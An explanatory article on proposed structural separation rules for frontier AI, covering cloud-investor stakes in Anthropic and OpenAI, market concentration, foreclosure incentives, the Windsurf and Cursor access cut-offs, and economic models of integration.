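# Structural separation rules for frontier AI: limits on investors, data control and mixing research with commercial use

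## What is structural separation, and who owns what in frontier AI?

Structural separation is a rule that forbids one company to own or control two specified lines of business. Governments have imposed such rules on railways, banks and telephone companies, mostly where one company ran a service that its own competitors could not do without. Researchers and lawyers now propose something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their proposals differ in which businesses they would pull apart:

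- A company that invests in a frontier developer could not also sell computing power or run a search engine.
- No company could keep exclusive control of data that others need to train competing models.
- The organisation that does AI research could not also put the results to commercial use.

Different authors put these ideas forward for different reasons, and all three remain proposals.

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are an example of the arrangements that worry people. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic since 2023, much of it through loans that convert into shares. It owned 14.6% of the company when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to the final prospectus (the document a company gives investors before it sells shares), as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg,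 2026). Anthropic, for its part, has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses them. Amazon resells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a fee. It also trains and sells its own Nova models, which compete with Claude.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that they might put their own need for computing power ahead of Anthropic's and might learn things about its operations that would help their competing products. The three companies' cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and, Lichtenberg reports, about 44% between January and September 2026. Prospectuses list even remote risks, so these warnings don't prove that the conflict of interest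 has harmed anyone yet, but they do mean that Anthropic regards it as real.

Amazon's shares carry no vote, although they become ordinary voting shares once Amazon sells them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders keep formal control through a single special share. Any influence Amazon has must therefore come mainly from the contracts and from Anthropic's need for computing power, and a law based only on voting rights would not cover it.

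### The four layers

Amazon can hold all these positions at once because AI products come out of a chain of businesses. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It traces a request to ChatGPT through all four. The user types into the ChatGPT application, which calls on a model (GPT-4 at the time of the article). The model runs in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, on servers in data centres. Those servers contain chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

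Businesses nearer the chips are "upstream" and businesses nearer the user are "downstream". "Compute" usually means chips and data-centre capacity together. Narechania and Sitaraman's model layer includes the data that developers collect and clean for training, the foundation models themselves (models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks), and the means by which outsiders reach a model. Outsiders usually do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model for a fee.

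Search is an application because people use it directly, and Google now places AI-written summaries above its search results. It is an unusual one because Google built its search audience long before it had a language model to put there. The owner of a search engine can show a new model to a huge audience on the day it is ready, which an independent developer cannot do.

*Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, work in every layer. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models and owns the dominant search engine. Microsoft designs some chips, runs the second-largest cloud, has its own models, and sells Office and the programming site GitHub. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud, offers its own models, and uses AI in its online shop and home devices. Economists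 call it vertical integration when one company owns several stages of the same supply chain.

### Four remedies that people tend to confuse

The strictest option for a lawmaker who objects to such an arrangement is structural separation proper. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, describes it as a complete ban on a company having any involvement, interest or ownership in the forbidden activity. An early example is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which tried to stop American railways from having an interest in the coal they carried. In AI, the article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes making Amazon, Microsoft and Google give up their cloud businesses, so that no company both runs the cloud and sells the models and applications that depend on it.

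Functional separation lets a company keep its second business but requires it to run that business at arm's length, with separate management, accounts and information. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took this approach in the 1970s, when it let telephone companies sell data processing only through separate affiliates. It even barred an affiliate from sharing a name or symbol with its parent. Khan counts such partial bans as structural separations, but in the stricter sense, which most of the argument about AI uses, they are a milder alternative.

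A neutrality rule obliges a company to serve similar customers on equal terms, including customers that compete with it, but leaves its ownership and organisation unchanged. One example is net neutrality, the rule that an internet provider must treat all traffic alike, which the FCC adopted in 2015 and voted to undo in 2017. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes the same kind of rule for foundation models. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Claude by default. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, might buy the start-up. Anthropic's executives said openly that they did not want to help a competitor, but Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. Under a neutrality rule, Anthropic would have had to show that the refusal was reasonable.

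Divestiture is a one-time forced sale of a business or shareholding. In 1982, AT&T settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to give up the local telephone companies that its long-distance rivals needed to reach their customers. A sale does not by itself stop the seller from entering the same business again later. The settlement therefore also set lasting limits on which businesses the companies could enter, and required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier the same access as AT&T. A judge supervised the arrangement for twelve years.

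The breakup of AT&T, the best-known divestiture, also included a separation and a neutrality rule, and Khan finds that most of the separations she studied came with a duty of equal access. The disagreement is over whether neutrality rules can work on their own. The Justice Department argued in the AT&T case that they could not, because a company banned from discriminating still has every reason to do it, and the regulator has to catch it each time.

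### Khan's six reasons for separating

Khan, a law scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, reviewed the history of separations in banking, transport and communications and found six recurring justifications.

1. A company that runs a service its competitors need has a reason to favour its own products. Lawmakers treated the temptation itself as enough of a threat, whether or not the company had yet given in to it. A bank that owned a copper business, in Khan's example, might refuse loans to other copper companies.
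2. A company with protected profits in one market can spend them on underselling rivals in another. The FCC feared that telephone monopolies would overcharge callers and use the money to offer cheap data processing.
3. Trouble in a side business can bring down a service that everybody relies on. When American banks moved into trading physical commodities, critics asked who would pay if a bank caused an oil spill.
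4. Where one company both makes and distributes news or entertainment, the public may get a narrower choice. American regulators restricted television networks partly for this reason.
5. Control of an essential service together with the businesses that depend on it gives a few people great economic power, which they can turn into political power.
6. A ban is simple to enforce. The regulator checks who owns what, and need not work out whether some customer received slightly slower service, which even the customer may not have noticed.

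Of these, the conflict of interest fits AI well, since Anthropic describes one in its own prospectus. The argument about protected profits fits less clearly. The FCC was concerned with regulated monopolies whose returns were close to guaranteed, while cloud companies earn large profits without that guarantee. Amazon's cloud business brings in 66% of the company's profits, according to Issues in Science and Technology, but it competes with Microsoft and Google for them. If the worry is simply that rich companies can afford to enter new markets, it applies to nearly every large firm.

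Khan concedes that simplicity also has a drawback, since a clear ban will catch some harmless arrangements and miss some harmful ones. The line between the separated activities can also be hard to draw. The FCC first distinguished data processing from communication, but after some years it found that the distinction did not work and had to redesign its rule. A rule for AI would have to define where a model ends and an application begins, and ChatGPT is sold as both together.

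### Who owns what at the end of 2026

No cloud company controls OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, holds 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board, while Microsoft holds 27% but does not appoint the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). In return for its investment, Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and receives a share of its revenue until 2030 (Sharma, 2026, *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*). In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*).

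In its 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, about twice the $11.9 billion in cash it had paid into the company by then. Both figures come from Microsoft's annual filing, as reported in CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. Sharma, who wants antitrust authorities to unwind these shareholdings, describes a loop in which a cloud company invests in a developer and then books the developer's spending on cloud services as revenue. That seems a fair description of the accounts, but it does not establish that OpenAI overpays, because OpenAI would have to buy compute from someone anyway.

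Anthropic has spread its dependence across more suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). A year later, alongside its public offering, Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) counts at least $269 billion in commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

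The main links look like this:

| Supplier | Developer | Kind of link | Terms | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | Shares | 14.6%, non-voting; 23.6% if Amazon converts all its loans | Nov 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Compute | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Nov 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Google | Anthropic | Shares | 13.4%, non-voting | Nov 2026 | Lichtenberg |
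| Google | Anthropic | Compute | At least about $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Nov 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Shares | Up to $5bn promised; bought more in the private sale of Nov 2026 | Nov 2025 | AllMind |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Compute | $30bn | Nov 2025 | AllMind |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Shares | $10bn in the private sale, after an earlier promise of up to $10bn | Nov 2026 | Technopolis News |
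| Microsoft | OpenAI | Shares | About 27%, valued at $135bn | July 2026 | Sharma |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Compute | A further $250bn | Oct 2025 | CRN Asia |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Shares | Billions of dollars invested | Jan 2026 | Ramzanali and Rajan |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Compute | OpenAI free to use Amazon's cloud after a change to its Microsoft contract | April 2026 | CentrumXP |

Several frontier developers are not in the table because they have no outside investor of this kind. Google develops Gemini itself, and Meta develops Llama. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of Grok. Amazon and Microsoft invest in other developers and also have their own models. Amazon has Nova as well as its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft told investors on an earnings call that it sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI through its cloud, and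 it also operates its own models.

An investor rule that covered only shareholdings in other companies would force Amazon to choose between its cloud business and its 14.6% of Anthropic, but would let Google keep its cloud business, its search engine and all of Gemini. A company could escape the rule by buying a developer outright or building its own, which would leave the market more integrated than before.

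### How concentrated are the cloud and the models?

Most of Khan's reasons presuppose a bottleneck, meaning a service that competitors cannot easily get elsewhere. One rough way to look for bottlenecks is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust agencies use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

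HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports an index of 1,410 for the cloud. This is the sum of the squared cloud revenue shares of Amazon (29%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (13%), or 841 + 400 + 169. It leaves out the smaller providers, so the true figure is somewhat higher. If the remaining 38% belonged to firms with 4% each, the index would be about 1,560, still below the threshold.

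At the model layer, the answer depends heavily on what one counts. The first four rows below are Akimitsu's figures. The last row applies the same formula to shares of business spending on model APIs: 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 8% for Meta. Ramzanali and Rajan take these shares from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
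|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, by company | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Model usage on one platform, by provider | 20 July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2026 to July, provisional | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Business spending on model APIs, by developer | 2025 | at least 2,834 | 3.5 |

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software developers to many different models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of its traffic in July 2026. That traffic excludes what large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Spending shares have the opposite bias because they capture the big contracts and give little weight to cheap or free models, however much people use them. The spending share is probably the more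 relevant measure of commercial power, and it is well above the threshold.

The developer figure is low because it counts releases, so a laboratory with ten models nobody uses weighs more than one with a single successful model. The country figure is high partly because merging two shares always raises the sum of their squares. For example, two 10% shares contribute 200 when separate and 400 when combined. Nearly all frontier developers are Chinese or American, so grouping them by country produces two large blocks. The 2026 figure is also based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040. The country figure is relevant to rivalry between states, but has little to do with whether a customer can switch suppliers.

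Akimitsu thinks the competition debate focuses on the wrong layers altogether. Further upstream, the concentration index reaches 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, where TSMC does about 90% of the work, and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing. Concentration alone would therefore be a weak reason to start with the cloud. The stronger reason is that separation addresses dependence on a competitor, and the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models, while ASML does not.

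The index also ignores who owns shares in whom, which is a particular problem for this subject. It treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated firms, with 21% and 40% of spending. If they were a single firm, the index would rise from 2,834 to 4,514. Because Google's 13.4% stake carries no votes, the real position is surely much closer to the lower number. How close depends on what Google gains or loses when Anthropic wins a customer, and on what Google can do about it as Anthropic's supplier.

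## How can an investor that also sells compute distort competition between AI models?

A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer usually also sells computing power to that developer's competitors. It may be able to raise the value of its shares by treating those competitors badly. Economists call this foreclosure: denying competitors an input or customers they need, or supplying them on worse terms. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw a similar danger that the makers of leading models might extend their market power to the applications others build on them.

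Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from one investigation. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about three partnerships, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion by the FTC's count. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They quoted internal documents but removed most names, so readers often learn only that "at least one" cloud company did something. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also did not study the effect on competition, because measuring it would require evidence from other companies in the market.

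Two of the agency's commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its chapter on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that chapter speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The objection seems fair for the report's predictions, but it doesn't apply to the description of the contracts, which Ferguson welcomed.

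### Withholding capacity

An investor that sells compute can distort competition most directly by refusing to sell it to a competing developer, or by making that developer wait. The competitor would normally go to another cloud, so a refusal hurts most when every cloud is short of chips. In late 2023, some developers waited months for them. According to the FTC's staff, one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of capacity but could not sign long contracts. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce chips.

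Start-ups could not get enough compute, while the cloud companies' partners received very large allocations. But a cloud company with no shares in any AI developer would also have put its biggest customers first, and nothing in the published documents shows that a cloud company withheld compute from a start-up to help its partner.

In one prominent case, a compute owner instead supplied a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen something closer to eightyfold. SpaceX, which owns the competing Grok models, rented Anthropic a good part of its own capacity, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported. Presumably the rent was worth more to SpaceX than the harm it could have done to Anthropic by refusing.

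### Serving competitors a little worse

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that companies selling access to models are less likely to refuse competitors outright than to give them slightly worse service over a long period. Such a company can leave its list prices alone and give competitors slower answers, more failed requests or later access to new features. Customers can't easily see this, and the supplier can blame a capacity shortage or a safety measure. A seller of raw compute has comparable options, such as giving competitors older chips, a lower place in the queue or a smaller discount.

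Besanson and Celani describe a timing strategy called "open early / closed late", in which a supplier offers generous terms while customers are still choosing and worse terms once they have built their products around its service. They also point out that speed differences can have innocent causes. A supplier's own application may respond faster simply because it runs in the same data centre as the model, so a speed gap is weak evidence of unfair treatment until someone has ruled out technical causes.

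### When does it pay to lose a customer?

Bad service drives customers away, and the investor then loses their money. Suppose a competing developer spends $10 billion a year on the investor's cloud, and the investor keeps 30% of that as profit. The investor lets the service slip, and the competitor moves 20% of its spending elsewhere. That costs the investor 30% of $2 billion, or $0.6 billion. Meanwhile the favoured developer picks up some of the competitor's customers, and its profit rises by $1.5 billion. The investor gets only its own share of that increase, so it comes out ahead if

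stake × $1.5bn > $0.6bn,

which means a stake of more than 40%.

Now suppose that the favoured developer, having more customers to serve, also buys another $1 billion of compute from the investor at the same margin. This brings back $0.3 billion, and the threshold falls to 20%. In general:

break-even stake = margin × (cloud sales lost − cloud sales gained) ÷ extra profit of the favoured developer

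These numbers are invented, so they can't be used to judge whether any real investor has crossed such a threshold. For comparison, Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic is below both thresholds, and Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI is between them. The result also changes a lot with the assumptions. The table keeps the favoured developer's extra profit at $1.5 billion throughout.

| What happens | Cloud profit lost | Break-even stake |
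|---|---|---|
| The competitor moves 20% of its spending | $0.6bn | 40% |
| The same, and the favoured developer buys $1bn more compute | $0.3bn | 20% |
| The competitor moves 20%, and the investor resells all the freed capacity at the same margin | $0 | Any stake pays |
| The competitor moves half its spending | $1.5bn | 100% |
| The competitor leaves altogether | $3.0bn | No stake pays |

The basic example's biggest omission is that a cloud company can resell capacity when a customer leaves. If chips are scarce, it can rent them to the next customer in the queue and lose very little. One cloud company in the FTC's study made much the same point about its own partner, saying that if the partner failed, the cloud company could sell the infrastructure to others or use it itself. The temptation to mistreat a competitor is therefore strongest in a shortage. The competitor also has the fewest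 alternatives then, so it may accept the bad service and keep paying.

The example also omits factors that make foreclosure less attractive. Other customers may leave for fear of the same treatment, and the victim may sue or make a claim under its contract. The example covers only one year, but a reputation for mistreating customers could last much longer.

The example also shows that the investor needs to control only its own cloud, not the developer. The incentive to degrade a competitor's service is strongest when a company owns a model outright, because it effectively has a 100% stake. On the numbers in the table's first row, Google would gain by degrading a competitor's service to help Gemini, but would lose by doing so to help Anthropic, where its stake is far below 40%. A rule that covers only shareholdings would not address full ownership.

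### Windsurf and Cursor

The best-documented refusal to supply in AI is the Windsurf case, which concerns access to a model, though the same trade-off applies to compute. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason for cutting off the start-up's access to Claude in June 2025 was its reported purchase by OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of compute. Nobody had yet confirmed the purchase, as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out, so as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still an independent customer.

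Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, yet they seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models on launch day, according to The American Bazaar (2025). This makes Kaplan's explanation more believable, and makes it less likely that Anthropic denied Windsurf such access simply to weaken a competing product. The refusal probably cost Anthropic little. It kept some of the revenue, because Windsurf's users could still reach Claude by entering their own API key and paying Anthropic directly. It was also short of compute, so it could use the freed capacity for other customers.

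OpenAI later acted similarly, announcing after SpaceX bought Cursor that it would end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November 2026. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), OpenAI was worried about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Elon Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, although nobody has accused Cursor itself of misuse.

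Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. IDC's analyst, who is inferring the motive from outside, suspects this was partly because Anthropic needs SpaceX's compute. If the analyst is right, SpaceX got better treatment for its own coding tool because it sells compute, without owning a share in Anthropic. A ban on compute sellers investing in developers would not have prevented either cut-off, because both involved a model developer supplying an application.

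### A formal model of the same trade-off

Besanson (2026), in a companion paper that is also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. One provider sells access to its AI model to several identical application companies and also runs an application of its own. Users judge each application by its quality:

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the service the provider supplies, e is the application company's own effort, and α is the weight of the provider's service in the result. The provider chooses how well to serve itself and its competitors. The competitors then decide whether to enter the market, and users divide themselves among the applications according to quality and price. The provider serves its own application better when

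α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · ρ · η ÷ q

The left side is the profit from winning users, where m is the profit margin on the provider's own application, S is its market share and s is the share of each competitor. The right side is the access fees the provider loses when bad service keeps competitors away. This loss depends on the fee p, the probability ρ that a competitor enters, and η, which measures how strongly entry responds to quality. The q on this side is the quality the competitors receive.

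The gap in service grows when the provider's application is more profitable or when users care more about the underlying service. It shrinks when access fees are high or when competitors can leave easily. Likewise, in the worked example, a provider with a lot of cloud revenue to lose favors its own application less. The provider in the model owns its application outright, but an investor with a 15% stake would count only 15% of the margin m, which makes the left-hand side much smaller.

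Besanson also scored real companies on a scale from 0 to 1, with predicted gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. These scores don't follow from the formula. The paper's inputs for Google are α = 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 competitors. Since S(1 − S) can never exceed 0.25, the left-hand side can't exceed about 0.084. The right-hand side is at least 0.0375 with the paper's other values, so Google's gap can't exceed about 0.05. The paper presents the scores as illustrations that rest partly on judgement. They deserve little weight, and the directions of the effects are more useful.

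Besanson's economic model has only one provider. Besanson concedes that the incentive weakens where customers can easily switch between providers, which is increasingly possible with software that routes requests to different models. The paper reports no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing tools built on Claude.

Besanson adds that a provider could keep its strongest model from competitors altogether. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about twelve partners in April 2026, but those partners included Google and Microsoft, which suggests that safety was the motive. Besanson would use structural separation only as a last resort, after neutrality rules, because separation gives up the savings from running both businesses together.

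### What an investor can learn

A cloud company can also help its own models by learning from the developers it supplies. The FTC's staff found that at least one cloud company had access to customer numbers for its partner's direct sales and looked at weekly revenue trends. One cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams, and one respondent described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

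Some of this knowledge was clearly meant for competing products. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. At least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The developers agreed to these terms in return for money and compute. Any harm to competition would come later. A developer that expects its investor to copy its work has less reason to do it, and new developers may only be able to get funding on the same terms.

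The documents mostly describe information passing from a developer to its own investor. An investor could also see the confidential plans of other developers that use its cloud and pass them to the developer it favours, but the published findings contain no example of this. The findings show that cloud companies see usage figures for every model in their marketplaces, whether or not they have invested in the developer, so selling their shares would not end this access. At least one cloud company used the figures in business decisions.

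### Money that comes back as cloud spending

Sharma describes a loop in which an investor's money returns as cloud revenue, and the FTC's staff found this loop in the contracts. For example, Anthropic reportedly committed in its 2023 contract with Amazon to spend $4 billion over five years. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion in return, according to press reports that the FTC collected.

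This arrangement can give a cloud company an advantage over other investors. Suppose it pays $4 billion for shares, and the developer spends $4 billion on its cloud at the 30% margin used earlier. The company makes $1.2 billion on the cloud sales, so the shares cost it a net $2.8 billion. An investment fund would pay the full $4 billion. The cloud company can therefore outbid the fund, or ask for better terms, even if it has no special insight into AI. The advantage exists only if the developer would otherwise have bought its compute elsewhere.

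At least one of the cloud companies said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

When a developer commits to its investor's cloud, competing clouds lose a customer they might have needed to grow, and the developer finds it harder to switch providers later. OpenAI was apparently still transferring its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their 2019 deal. A developer that builds its software around Amazon's chips also has to rewrite part of it to use anyone else's.

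One contract went further and effectively barred the developer from offering newer or better models on its own service than on its partner's cloud. Such a clause protects the cloud's customers from getting inferior models, but it also stops the developer from competing with its own distributor.

These ties have loosened since the FTC collected its evidence in 2024, and neither developer now depends on a single cloud by contract.

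### Shares in several developers

An investor with shares in competing developers has a different reason to distort competition, because it can lose money when they compete. Suppose it owns 15% of developer A and 15% of developer B. A considers a price cut that would raise its own profit by $1 billion and lower B's by $1.4 billion, with the difference going to users. An investor with shares only in A would gain $150 million and welcome the cut. The investor with shares in both would gain $150 million from A but lose $210 million from B, so it would prefer that A not cut its price.

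To act on this preference, the investor needs some influence over A. That influence could come from votes, a right to be consulted, or the power to decide how much new capacity A gets. The FTC's staff found consultation rights in at least one partnership and advance notice of important decisions in at least one. They did not study whether holding shares in several developers weakens competition, which remains a theoretical possibility in AI.

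The same shares also make foreclosure less attractive. In the earlier example, the investor needed a 40% stake. If it also owns 10% of the competitor, whose profit falls by $1.5 billion, it bears $0.15 billion of that loss, and the threshold rises to 50%. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less reason to sabotage either of them and benefits more if they stop undercutting each other.

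A cloud company may also put less effort into competing models of its own once it has a partner. Executives at one company agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense given what they had already invested in their partner. To the company this avoids waste, but it could leave customers with one fewer serious competitor to choose from.

### What joint ownership can save

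Joint ownership can also lower prices by removing a problem called double marginalisation. When two companies in a supply chain each add a profit margin, the final price can be higher than a single owner would charge, which leaves both the companies and their customers worse off.

Suppose a cloud company spends $2 to supply each unit of compute, and a developer uses one unit of compute for each unit of AI service it sells. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 10 − P units of the service. The cloud company profits most by charging the developer $6 per unit of compute, and the developer then profits most by charging customers $8. The developer sells 2 units, and the two companies together make $12. A single owner of both would charge customers $6, sell 4 units and make $16.

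A small shareholding brings little of this benefit. If the cloud company owned 15% of the developer, it would lower its price slightly, to about $5.68, and customers would pay $7.84. Even without common ownership, the companies could do better with a contract that supplies compute near cost and shares the profit in some other way.

FTC staff found that some discounts in real partnerships were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, although they could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar terms. Such discounts are hard to judge because they reduce the double margin for the favoured developer but put any competitor that can't get them at a disadvantage.

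Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled when integration helps users. In their model a developer licenses an AI model to a separate company, the deployer, which adapts it into an application. After one period a newcomer offers a competing model. If the developer and the deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears, so it pays to put more effort into the application. But the merged company must keep using its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. The deployer's effort, which in the model equals the application's quality, is at first

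(1 + openness) × (revenue per unit of use − licence fee) ÷ (2 × adaptation cost)

and a merger sets the fee to zero. Openness measures how much the developer publishes to make adaptation easier. Much of that material also helps with adapting the newcomer's model.

The outcome then depends on how much the deployer learns about one particular model by using it. Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with revenue of 5, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5, an adaptation cost of 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5. If learning is weak, the separate deployer produces a quality of 3.1 in the first period, then switches to the newcomer and reaches 14.1. With no learning, the merged company produces 6.25 in both periods. Users therefore gain from the merger at first but lose much more later. Solving the equations with these numbers shows that users do better under the merger once first-period experience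 cuts the cost of later adaptation by about half.

Xu and colleagues model a merger between a developer and an application company, so their results apply only partly to a cloud company with a minority stake. They also assume that the competing AI models are equally capable and that the newcomer enters the market regardless. If integration discouraged newcomers from entering, users could lose more than the basic model implies. In an extension, users lose less when the merged company can use the newcomer's AI model for some of its work. For real partnerships, it therefore matters a lot whether the developer and its investor remain free to deal with others.

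Fiercer competition may not always help users. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one AI model provider that sells to two competing application companies. In this setting, measures to sharpen price competition helped consumers only when computing or data preparation was expensive. In other cases, lower prices left the companies with too little reason to improve their products. The analysis does not include foreclosure or a merged firm, so it is not evidence for or against separation itself.

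The other saving comes from designing chips, data centres and models to suit each other. Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers on future Trainium chips, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip. One participant in the FTC's study estimated that such work had improved the chips' performance for the price. Better chips could eventually benefit competing developers too, if the cloud company rents them to everyone.

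Amazon and Anthropic do this work as separate companies under contract, as do Microsoft and OpenAI. Selling the shares would not force them to stop, though a cloud company might be less willing to design a chip around the needs of a developer it had no stake in. Google does all of this work within one company, so a rule that split its businesses would put more of the savings at risk.

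## What would a rule keeping compute owners out of frontier models say?

Four published proposals would separate compute from AI models, but they differ in what they would prohibit. Some would require Nvidia to sell its shares in AI developers, while others would probably let it keep them. Only one comes with draft legal text, which shows how much a short phrase like "cloud companies may not own models" leaves open.

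### Where to draw the line

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it, models and applications. They compare cloud computing to electricity, a standard product that a utility sells to anyone for any use. A cloud company with no models or applications of its own would have no downstream business to favour. Chips are below the cloud in their scheme, so Amazon and Google could keep designing them.

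Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, puts the line in nearly the same place, but describes it in terms that a court could apply. Cloud companies sell three kinds of service:

- Infrastructure as a service is the rental of processing power, storage and networks, on which customers install whatever software they like.
- Platform as a service adds an operating system and programming tools, which the cloud company looks after while customers run their own applications.
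- Software as a service is a finished application, such as email in a web browser.

Ramzanali would separate infrastructure and platforms from AI models, AI applications and finished software. Infrastructure and platform services are the most standardised part of the cloud, and other technologies depend on them. Ramzanali thinks nobody could separate infrastructure from platforms at present. The market for finished software is less concentrated.

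This line would also affect many companies outside frontier AI. Microsoft sells Office as an online service, so it would have to choose between Office and its Azure cloud even if it had never worked on AI.

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists four options. The first would keep cloud companies out of foundation models, which would let Microsoft keep both Azure and Office. The second would make the big technology companies give up their cloud businesses. The third would keep foundation model companies out of other AI markets, which could force OpenAI to give up its ChatGPT application. The fourth would stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. It targets Nvidia, which a rule about cloud companies might not cover.

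Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, proposed the broadest rule in October 2026. Under her National AI Charter Act framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. She wants to stop chip companies as well as cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

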